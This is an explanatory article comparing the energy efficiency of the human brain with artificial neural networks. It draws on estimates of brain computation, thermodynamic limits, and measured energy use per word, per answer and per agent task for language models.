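# Can artificial neural networks be made efficient enough for general intelligence?

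## What does "efficient enough" mean?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it has learned rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems use such networks. Their design is loosely based on the brain, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest data centres that train and run networks draw hundreds of megawatts.

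Whether that difference stands between today's networks and general intelligence depends on what is being measured. Someone who says the brain is a million times more efficient than a computer may be referring to a single step of arithmetic, the electricity used to produce an answer, or the amount of text a machine needs before it can answer. These gaps differ in size and need different remedies.

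### What a network computes

The learned numbers are the network's weights, also called parameters. A weight corresponds loosely to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The network's units, which resemble simplified nerve cells, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as turning negative values into zero. Without that function, many layers would be mathematically equivalent to one. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs a million multiplications and about as many additions. Nearly all of a network's work consists of these multiplications and additions.

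A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. An ordinary model uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion FLOP per token.

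Training sets the network's weights. The network receives an example, and a training program measures how far the output is from the desired one, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over a great many examples. Inference means running the finished network, usually with the weights fixed. Training takes far more computation than running the network once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image recogniser that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and about 10^19, a billion times more, to train.

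Joules measure energy, and watts measure power, the rate at which something uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a brain running at 20 watts uses 72,000 joules in an hour. That is 0.02 kilowatt-hours, the unit used on electricity bills.

### Two formulas

For a network that already knows how to do something:

**Energy per task = energy per operation × operations per task**

For a network that has yet to learn it:

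**Energy to acquire a skill = energy per operation × operations per example × number of examples**

For example, if a chip uses a trillionth of a joule per operation, the 100-billion-weight model needs 0.2 joules for a token and 200 joules for a 1,000-token answer, which is as much energy as a brain uses in ten seconds. Classifying a picture with ResNet-152 would take a hundredth of a joule, and training it would take 10 million joules, or just under 3 kilowatt-hours. These figures are idealised because real chips use part of their time and power waiting for data.

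Hardware mainly changes the first term, energy per operation, which must include the energy used to fetch numbers as well as to do the arithmetic. Carlsmith stresses that if a machine cannot store its data or deliver it fast enough, its arithmetic units sit idle, whatever its advertised FLOP/s. Software sets the other terms. A smaller network, or one that uses only some of its weights for each input, does fewer operations per task, and a better learning method needs fewer examples.

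Software and hardware efficiency are not entirely separate. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 is a software decision, but it saves the most when the chip has circuits for 4-bit numbers. Batching, which means processing many users' requests together, is also done in software, but it lowers the energy per operation because the chip reads the weights from memory once for all the requests.

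The energy a task takes is the energy per operation times the number of operations, so savings in the two multiply. A chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation, running an algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations, cuts the energy per task a hundredfold. A network whose energy per operation is close to the brain's can still use too much energy if it does far more operations than the task requires.

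Neither formula accounts for copying. Each person must learn a skill from the beginning, but Moravec (1998) pointed out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that a trained program can be copied, so each customer receives one that is already trained. Even a large training cost may therefore come to very little per task if enough people use the program.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

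General intelligence is usually defined by performance alone. A system has it if it can do whatever intellectual work a person can do, at a comparable standard. Carlsmith uses a similar definition when he grants that a powerful enough computer could perform "any cognitive task that the human brain can". A machine that met this standard would qualify even if it were enormous and needed its own power station.

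The rival definition makes efficiency part of intelligence itself. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI family of benchmarks, plots every system's score against its cost per task on its *Leaderboard*, because it holds that true intelligence means solving problems efficiently as well as solving them. On this view, a system that spends heavily to reach the right answer has shown less intelligence than one that reaches it cheaply.

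Under the second definition, an inefficient machine counts as less intelligent by stipulation, which partly settles in advance whether efficiency holds networks back. The performance definition leaves that question to evidence, so it is the better one to use here. But the second accounts for a problem that the first misses. A system that needs a million examples of every new task will struggle where that many examples don't exist, however much electricity it uses.

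The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not met before. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier answers is of limited help. Most people find the first version's puzzles easy. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with interactive, game-like environments, where the system has to learn what works by trying things. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The run used ARC Prize's standard harness, the program around the model that, among other things, lets it carry its own notes forward.

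### Three meanings of "enough"

In the weakest sense, a system is efficient enough if someone can build and power it at all. That depends on the supply of chips, grid connections and cooling. A machine that needs 10 megawatts meets this standard today, but one that needs more electricity than a continent generates does not.

A second meaning is commercial. Moravec argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, and he put the threshold at a "brain" for about $1,000. This standard compares the cost of a machine with human wages, which have almost nothing to do with the energy a brain uses. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's electricity for a brain would cost a third of a cent. Electricity for a machine that used fifty times as much would still cost only 15 cents an hour, though its owner would also have to pay for the chips.

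By the strictest standard, a network is efficient enough only if it can do the same work as the brain on 20 watts. This standard matters for battery-powered robots and for anyone who wants to know whether engineers have understood how the brain does so much on so little power, but it matters little to a business that rents computing by the hour.

A system can pass the commercial test and fail the test of parity. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, for example, describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for desktop computers. The network solved 44% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The 67 cents covered both training and answering, so each correct answer cost less than half a cent. At $15 an hour, 67 cents buys under three minutes of a person's time, which is too little to solve 176 puzzles. The result is self-reported,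 and a person would also have solved many of the puzzles the network got wrong, but the network was plainly cheaper on the ones it got right.

Nvidia rates the card at 575 watts, nearly thirty times the brain's 20. At full power, it would use about 0.86 kilowatt-hours in the hour and a half. If a person took two minutes on each of the 400 puzzles, which is an assumption, they would need more than thirteen hours, and their brain would use about 0.27 kilowatt-hours. Measured by total energy, the ratio falls to roughly three because the card finishes sooner, though the person would score higher. A claim that a machine "matches the brain" therefore needs to specify power or energy, since power matters for the battery and cooling, and energy for the work done.

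### Earlier answers

People have compared the efficiency of brains and computers for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. In *The Computer & the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) estimated that the brain used 10 watts and had 10 billion nerve cells, or a billionth of a watt per cell. A vacuum tube used 5 to 10 watts and a transistor perhaps a tenth of a watt. He estimated that these artificial parts used 10^8 to 10^9 times as much power as nerve cells but were 10^4 to 10^5 times faster, so the brain performed about 10^4 times as many actions per unit of energy.

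He had good reason to distrust that last step. It assumes that many slow parts can replace a few fast ones, but in some calculations each step needs the result of the one before. He expected efficient brains to work in parallel and efficient machines to work in sequence, each with a different logical organisation.

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, repeated the exercise with microchips in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). He calculated that a microprocessor did 10 million operations a second on one watt, or 10^-7 joules per operation. The brain did about 10^16 synaptic operations a second on a few watts, or about 10^-16 joules each, a billion times less. Mead thought that smaller transistors would cut the microprocessor's energy per operation by a factor of 100 before reaching physical limits, so a digital machine working at the brain's rate would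 always need about 10 megawatts.

His solution was to build circuits that work like nervous tissue, using the physics of the transistor directly instead of long chains of on-off switches. He called these systems neuromorphic. He also divided the nervous system into three levels, with elementary functions at the bottom, the representation of information above them, and "organizing principles" at the top. He said all three differ from those of engineered machines.

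Stanford University's *Our Technology*, from a neuromorphic laboratory, calls Mead's forecast correct, comparing one computer instruction with one activation of a synapse. But the forecast was much too pessimistic about the arithmetic of neural networks. Carlsmith puts Nvidia's V100, a chip already on sale when he wrote, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the V100 draws about 300 watts. That is 3 × 10^-12 joules per operation, about 300 times less than the minimum Mead expected. At that efficiency, performing as many operations as Mead attributed to the brain would take 30 kilowatts instead of the 10 megawatts his forecast implied.

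The roboticist Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil asked instead when enough computing power would be cheap. Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job of detecting edges and motion. Matching the retina took 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he put its requirement at 10^14 instructions per second and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil put the requirement at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020.

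Carlsmith's price for the V100 in that year, about $10,000, allows a rough comparison. The chip reached Moravec's number at ten times his price, while $1,000 worth of it fell short of Kurzweil's number by a factor of about 2,000. Most of the difference between these results comes from their disagreement over how much computation the brain performs, and estimates of that still range over several orders of magnitude.

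Neither man thought hardware alone would be enough, though critics often read them as if they did. Kurzweil called processing power necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to take until 2029. The objection that hardware is not enough is older than either forecast. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that what was missing was theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy joking that the field was short by two Newtons and three Einsteins. In 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained, in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, that programmers did not seem able to write much better software as computers got much faster.

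The economist Robin Hanson also questioned this in a exchange with Moravec, hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress followed the power of the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? The question seems meant to show that the idea was absurd, but it looks less absurd now that a few companies with enormous computers do so much of the leading work.

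Machine learning has since changed the objection. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Lanier's programmers no longer have to write the skill by hand, but someone still has to pay for the training run and find the examples, so the second formula matters as much as the first.

The part of the old objection that still stands is the claim that more efficient arithmetic and more training will not produce general intelligence, because today's systems lack an organising layer that controls what the network works on, what it remembers, which parts of it run and when it stops. This layer might be inside the network or in ordinary software around it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) comes close to arguing for a layer inside the network when it calls the present gaps architectural.

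## How much computation does the brain do, and at what energy cost?

Researchers can estimate how much computing power would be enough for a computer to do everything a brain does, but they can't measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, because nerve cells don't add and multiply numbers the way a chip does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares making such an estimate to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting the existing bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

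Carlsmith considers four methods of estimating the brain's computation. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between cells. The functional method takes the computation used by a program that already does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses physics to calculate the most computation that 20 watts could power, and the communication method starts from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight.

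### Counting spikes

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a fibre, the axon, which branches to reach thousands of synapses. At each one it can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron towards firing or away from it. Carlsmith reasons that whatever happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. His basic calculation is:

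**10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s**

In the simplest model, one FLOP is enough for each spike that reaches a synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the model only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total when one arrives. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates of a synapse's storage capacity range from under one bit to about five.

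Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire around 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate because the brain doesn't have enough energy for neurons to fire that often. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie took the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, subtracted what it needs for upkeep and divided the remainder by the energy each spike uses. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) explains that this gives an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie also calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body does.

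Carlsmith then allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover details such as how a spike's effect rises and fades. Computing when each neuron fires might take 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for all 10^11 neurons. He thinks learning, meaning the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons, plausibly fits in the same range, though he is less sure of this. His overall estimate is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

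Within that range, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that it needs more than 10^21. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

He also assumes a machine with as much memory and bandwidth as it can use. At one byte per synapse, the weights alone would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, thousands of times what a single graphics chip of that period held. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the brain, he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step.

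### The case for higher figures

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, are one reason to think 10^17 is too low. They can respond disproportionately when several inputs arrive close together, so one neuron may behave like a small network. The simplest model omits this because it treats dendrites as passive wires. Kurzweil once allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for such interactions, which gave an upper bound of 10^19 calculations a second. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron, and Carlsmith notes that their result could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

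That number is the amount of computation one particular kind of network needs to imitate a neuron. A simpler model might imitate the neuron as well, and the brain may not rely on every detail that the network reproduces.

Slow chemical signals may also add to the brain's computation. Neurons release substances that spread beyond a single synapse and change how whole groups of cells respond, and a model that ignored them might behave wrongly. Carlsmith accepts that they may matter but doubts they add much to the total, because they act slowly and without precise targets. If a model tracked a hundred such chemicals at every neuron and updated each one ten times a second, at one FLOP per update, it would need 10^14 FLOP/s, well inside his range. The argument fails if the chemistry inside each cell does a great deal of processing. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors in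 2002 and reached 10^21 calculations a second.

There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy and many seem to duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful. Carlsmith finds these reasons stronger than those for a higher estimate, though he adds that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that less would not be.

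### Scaling up from parts of the brain

The functional method doesn't require deciding which biological details matter, but its estimates vary widely. Moravec's estimate for the retina left out much of what the retina does, such as adapting to changing light and anticipating movement. Deep networks that predict the retina's output need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on whether the estimate is scaled up by mass, neurons, synapses or energy.

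Image recognition suggests a lower figure. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. If the primary visual cortex, which has between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons, did only this work, scaling up by neuron count would give about 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and the networks make mistakes that people don't. Because estimates from this method range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, they can't do much to narrow the mechanistic range.

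For the communication method, Carlsmith relies on an estimate by AI Impacts, a research group, that the brain's signals cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections each second. Supercomputers on a similar test crossed about 1.7 billion connections per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s of computing capacity. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But there is little reason to expect the same ratio, because it reflects how much arithmetic capacity computer designers chose to install for each unit of communication. The method would overestimate the arithmetic done by a brain that devotes much of its resources to communication. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and says he hasn't vetted the numbers.

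### The limit set by heat

The limit method is based on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. The original version concerns erasing a single bit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020).

Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that means absorbing heat of at least kT ln 2. Body temperature is 310 kelvin:

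**1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased**

At that energy per erasure, 20 watts is enough for about 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith also quotes a figure of 1.6 × 10^22 from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who used less than half the correct energy per bit for body temperature.

A cap on the brain's bit erasures per second also caps the FLOP/s a computer would need to replace it only if the brain erases at least one bit for each of those FLOPs. In principle, a computation that keeps enough information to run backwards needn't erase anything, but neurons don't seem to work that way. A neuron accumulates charge from its inputs and wipes it out when it fires, so Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, argue that Landauer's limit applies to neurons. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true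 FLOP/s requirement is unlikely to exceed the cap.

The cap on erasures is very loose. Divided among all the brain's synapses, it comes to between 7 million and 70 million erasures per synapse per second, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike per second.

### Simulating a brain is a different task

Claims that an artificial brain would need its own power station often come from estimates for simulating a biological brain. A simulation succeeds if it reproduces what cells or molecules do, whether or not that detail contributes to thinking, so the computation it needs depends on how much detail the modeller wants. Carlsmith reports estimates that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2008. The power figures below are based on the efficiency of Nvidia's V100, about 3 × 10^-12 joules per operation.

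| What the simulation reproduces | FLOP/s | Power at V100 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 3 kilowatts |
| Individual spikes | 10^18 | 3 megawatts |
| The chemistry inside cells | 10^25 | 30 terawatts, roughly ten times the world's electricity use |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | Tens of thousands of times the output of the Sun |

Gigawatts correspond to about 10^21 FLOP/s, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. Other gigawatt claims are based on old hardware. *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006) reports the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen's estimate that the brain handles 10^16 synaptic events a second on 10 watts and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. That computer would use 10^-7 joules per event, the same efficiency as the microprocessors Mead described in 1990.

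Brain simulations run into memory limits early. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) modelled 1.5 billion neurons and varied the number of synapses per neuron from 100 to 1,000. The simulations used between 100 and 1,000 graphics chips, partly because the synapses took up so much memory, and adding chips increased the time spent on communication. A later version, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), reached 15 billion neurons on 1,000 chips, but with only 100 synapses per neuron. That is about 1.5 × 10^12 synapses in total, less than 2% of the lowest estimate for a human brain. The team also had to adjust the strength of the synapses to make the neurons fire at a chosen average rate of 7.6 spikes a second.

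A brain simulation can take a lot of computation without being able to solve problems. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By then, programs that did not resemble any animal's nervous system could translate text and win at Go.

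### Where the brain's energy goes

An energy budget for the brain depends just as much on what counts as computation. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts and communication uses 3.5. These figures leave out most of the brain's 20 watts because they cover only the cortex and exclude the energy lost in converting glucose to ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy.

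Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, distinguishes communication, which moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, from computation, which turns inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as making a small estimate or prediction from its inputs and encoding the result in the time between its spikes. Sending those spikes along the axon and releasing chemicals at the synapses count as communication.

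An engineer might well divide the work differently, because the release of chemicals at a synapse is part of how the brain applies a weight, which in an artificial network is the multiplication itself. It would also be unfair to compare the 0.1 watts with a chip's total power, which includes moving data. For energy per operation, the brain's comparable figure is closer to the full 20 watts.

Levy and Calvert also find that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times more energy per bit than the physical ideal. The earlier paper by Levy and colleagues gives a simplified version of the calculation. Raising a neuron's voltage by 16 thousandths of a volt, from rest to the point of firing, takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, each bit takes 4.5 × 10^-14 joules, more than ten million times Landauer's limit. Including inhibition, the signals that hold a neuron back from firing,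 raises the energy per bit about a hundredfold.

The same paper, however, also proposes a much narrower definition, which counts as computation only the last step, in which a neuron adds up the molecular gates that have opened near the start of its axon. On that definition, communication uses 99.998% of the energy, and part of the computation happens close to Landauer's limit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) goes further and treats movements of single protons within those gates as logical operations. On that count, the cortex performs more than 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second and works at the limit. The same tissue can therefore be rated a hundred million times worse than ideal or almost perfect, depending on what counts as an operation, so a figure for the brain's efficiency means very little without that definition.

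By Carlsmith's count, the brain uses 20 watts to send 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, so each one uses between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-12 joules, at least 200 times Mead's figure. The brain's total power and abilities are the same under either count. If it performs fewer operations than Mead thought, each one uses more energy and each task requires fewer of them, so more of the brain's advantage must come from needing fewer operations.

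Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues found that effortful tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). That is about one extra watt. Much of the brain's remaining energy use keeps cells alive and ready to fire, and supports activity that continues whether or not a person is working on anything. The brain therefore uses about 2,400 joules in two minutes of work on a puzzle, only about 120 more than in two minutes of rest. A comparison with a machine has to either include idle power for both or exclude it for both.

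### How the brain saves energy

Laughlin and Sejnowski, in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, include energy among the constraints that governed the evolution of the cortex. The most obvious way for neurons to save energy is to spike rarely. Zimmer notes that the cortex uses only enough energy to power about 1% of its neurons at once. Each spike also carries more information when spikes are rare, because an unlikely event is more informative than an expected one.

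A synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so the brain has to deliver spikes but doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory.

The brain also keeps its wires short. *Making BREAD* describes how the brain packs its wiring in three dimensions, with dense connections between nearby neurons and sparse ones over long distances, yet keeps any two neurons only a few links apart. The long-distance fibres, known as white matter, make up about half the brain but use less energy than the grey matter they connect.

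The brain also saves energy by running slowly. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while chips run billions of cycles a second. Low speed lets the brain work at low voltage, with signals of about a tenth of a volt. The energy needed to charge a given wire or membrane rises with the square of the voltage, so charging it to a tenth of the voltage takes a hundredth of the energy.

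### Is the brain near the practical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain-like computing, argues that savings like these have brought the brain close to the best that physics allows in practice. His claims were disputed enough that someone offered money for an independent check. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* includes his own summary of them.

Cannell rejects kT ln 2 as a realistic target. If a switch holds its state behind an energy barrier E, the chance that heat flips it is roughly e^(−E/kT). When E equals kT ln 2, that chance is one half and the switch is useless. A barrier of one electronvolt, about 50 times higher, cuts the chance to around one in 10^16.

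He then applies this to wires, modelling a wire as a chain of elements, each about a nanometre long. Each element needs up to an electronvolt to pass on a bit, or about 10^-19 joules per nanometre. He estimates that the brain has a billion metres of wiring carrying perhaps 10 bits a second, which would take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable.

Cannell calculates the energy used by synapses separately, assuming that each one multiplies by representing a number as an amount of electric charge. Charge comes in discrete carriers whose random behaviour makes the result less precise, and each extra bit of precision takes four times as many carriers. Eight-bit precision takes about 10^5 carriers and 10^-15 joules per multiplication, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second need 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses perhaps ten times the sum of these two minimums. Cannell concludes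 that a machine as capable as a brain will arrive only when hardware has little room left to improve, and that it will have to be built much like a brain.

Critics first challenged the wire model with the example of an ordinary network cable, which carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end. Even at 5 watts per end, that is 10^-20 joules per bit per nanometre, a tenth of Cannell's figure. He replies that such cables are far too thick to pack into a brain or a chip, and that his figure matches measurements of the tiny wires in real chips. That match is good evidence about today's chips, but it doesn't show that better wires are physically impossible. Critics also point out that a high energy barrier makes a bit reliable without the machine having to lose all that energy as heat.

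The estimate for synapses depends heavily on assuming eight bits of precision. Some measurements of real synapses are closer to five bits, which would reduce the number of carriers by a factor of 64. Cannell replies that learning needs more precision than running a finished network, and that the most precise synapses would dominate the average. Digital circuits can add precision using much less energy than his analogue ones, although he expects the two to use about the same energy at around eight bits.

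Even if all of Cannell's numbers are right, they give only the least energy needed to do what the brain does in the way the brain does it. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a person who takes thirty seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers uses 3 × 10^16 FLOP, while a chip needs one. Mental arithmetic is an extreme case because evolution never selected for it, and vision may leave much less room for savings. Cannell doubts that any conventional computer could do everything a brain does on a small fraction of its energy. He may be right, but that depends on whether much more efficient algorithms exist, which can't be determined from Landauer's limit.

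## What does a machine spend on work that a person can do?

A language model uses about as much energy per word it produces as a person speaking, or less. But it often uses several times as much energy to finish a job as the brain of a person doing the same work, because a model working through a long job processes far more text than it delivers.

### Energy per word

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) finds that language models use distinctly less energy per word than people. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, and a brain running at 20 watts uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or about 6 joules per spoken word. For the machines, the paper uses published measurements of 12 language models on the H100 and B200, two of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and doubles the energy per token on the assumption that a word is two tokens.

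Measurements in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) show how large the margin can be. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, ran on a B200 and used 0.15 joules per token in conversation and 0.31 when solving problems, or 0.3 to 0.6 joules per word. These figures cover only the graphics chip, and such chips account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Including the rest of the data centre's power raises the range to 0.75 to 1.5 joules per word, at most a quarter of the speaker's figure. The low figures also depend on batching, as the chip was processing 128 to 512 requests at once.

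A brain does much more than talk, but Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 of its watts toward the words because a person can't switch off sight or the control of breathing to save energy. If only the extra watt or so used for effortful thinking counted, a spoken word would take 0.3 joules, about the same as Qwen's figure, which still includes its chip's idle power.

Speech may also be a poor measure of thought. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes before announcing a move uses 12,000 joules to produce a few words. Olin-Ammentorp replies that speech carries about ten bits a second, and that people manage a similar rate when they solve a Rubik's cube or play a video game. Speech is therefore a reasonable measure of a brain's output, but it doesn't account for thinking that a person never expresses. The same problem arises in measuring models, now that many of them reason at length before answering.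 Qwen wrote an average of 627 tokens per reply in conversation and 7,035 per problem, so its energy per response rose from 95 joules to 2,192.

### Energy per synaptic operation

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the brain with AI accelerators by operations per second per watt. He multiplies the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes a second and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey he uses fall below the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. He expects the gap could close within a decade if the trend continues.

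The brain's score depends heavily on the assumptions. Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 spikes a second lowers it to between 0.8 and 8 trillion, and more chips reach the lower end of that range. A synaptic event may also be worth less than a multiplication, because a spike is all or nothing and a neuron may need several to convey what a chip sends as one 8-bit number. But it may instead be worth much more, and at Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike, the brain's score is 350 to 3,500 trillion, far beyond the chips that only just reach 3.5 trillion.

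Chips use more energy than brains per operation but less per word, because the model performs far fewer operations for each word. Qwen 3 32B performs about 64 billion FLOP per token, so 0.15 joules per token is about 2.4 × 10^-12 joules per operation, or 8 to 80 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure for a synapse. But the model performs only about 130 billion operations per word, while a speaker's brain has 20 to 200 trillion synaptic events in the time it takes to say one. Many of those events have nothing to do with the word, but a machine that does only one job can still use less energy in total with much less efficient arithmetic.

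### Energy per answer

Google measured its Gemini assistant in production and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). That figure includes cooling and spare machines kept ready for busy periods. A narrower method gave 0.10 watt-hours. A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds.

Later estimates are close to Google's. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026) puts the median query to a leading model at 0.31 watt-hours, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates for many kinds of task and settled on 0.34 for a short chat answer. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 for a query to a free chatbot, but that figure includes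 a share of the energy used to develop the model.

These production figures weaken Olin-Ammentorp's result. Bahi's short answer has 250 to 500 visible tokens, or about 190 to 375 words, so each word takes between 3 and 6.5 joules, about what a speaker uses. The leading commercial models are probably larger than the open ones in the benchmarks, and the production figures include more of the data centre. But people usually write more slowly than they speak. At 20 words a minute, a writer's brain uses 60 joules per word.

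Reasoning takes much more energy. Chung and colleagues found that graphics chips used an average of 4,625 joules per response to problems, compared with 184 per response in conversation. A brain uses 4,625 joules in just under four minutes. Bahi's figure for a reasoning answer is 4.7 watt-hours, which includes energy used by more of the data centre. A brain uses that much in 14 minutes. His range is 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study.

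The top of that range may be too high. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses a modelled estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a long GPT-5 prompt with a high reasoning setting and 1,500 output tokens. That is 81 joules per output token, about 260 times what Qwen used on problems. Either the token count leaves out much hidden reasoning or the estimate is based on very inefficient equipment. *Energy use of AI inference* finds that well-known estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions were 4 to 20 times too high.

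### An agent's run on a one-hour task

An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, so that the model can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. At every step the model must process the history of the job so far. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in software projects. It found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Two of the models averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 did.

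Two million tokens is therefore a plausible amount for a job that takes a programmer an hour. Most of them take little computation to process, because the provider saves its intermediate results for text the model has already read and reuses them at the next step. Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Tokens reread in this way made up 96% of the total, and the model's output made up 0.4%.

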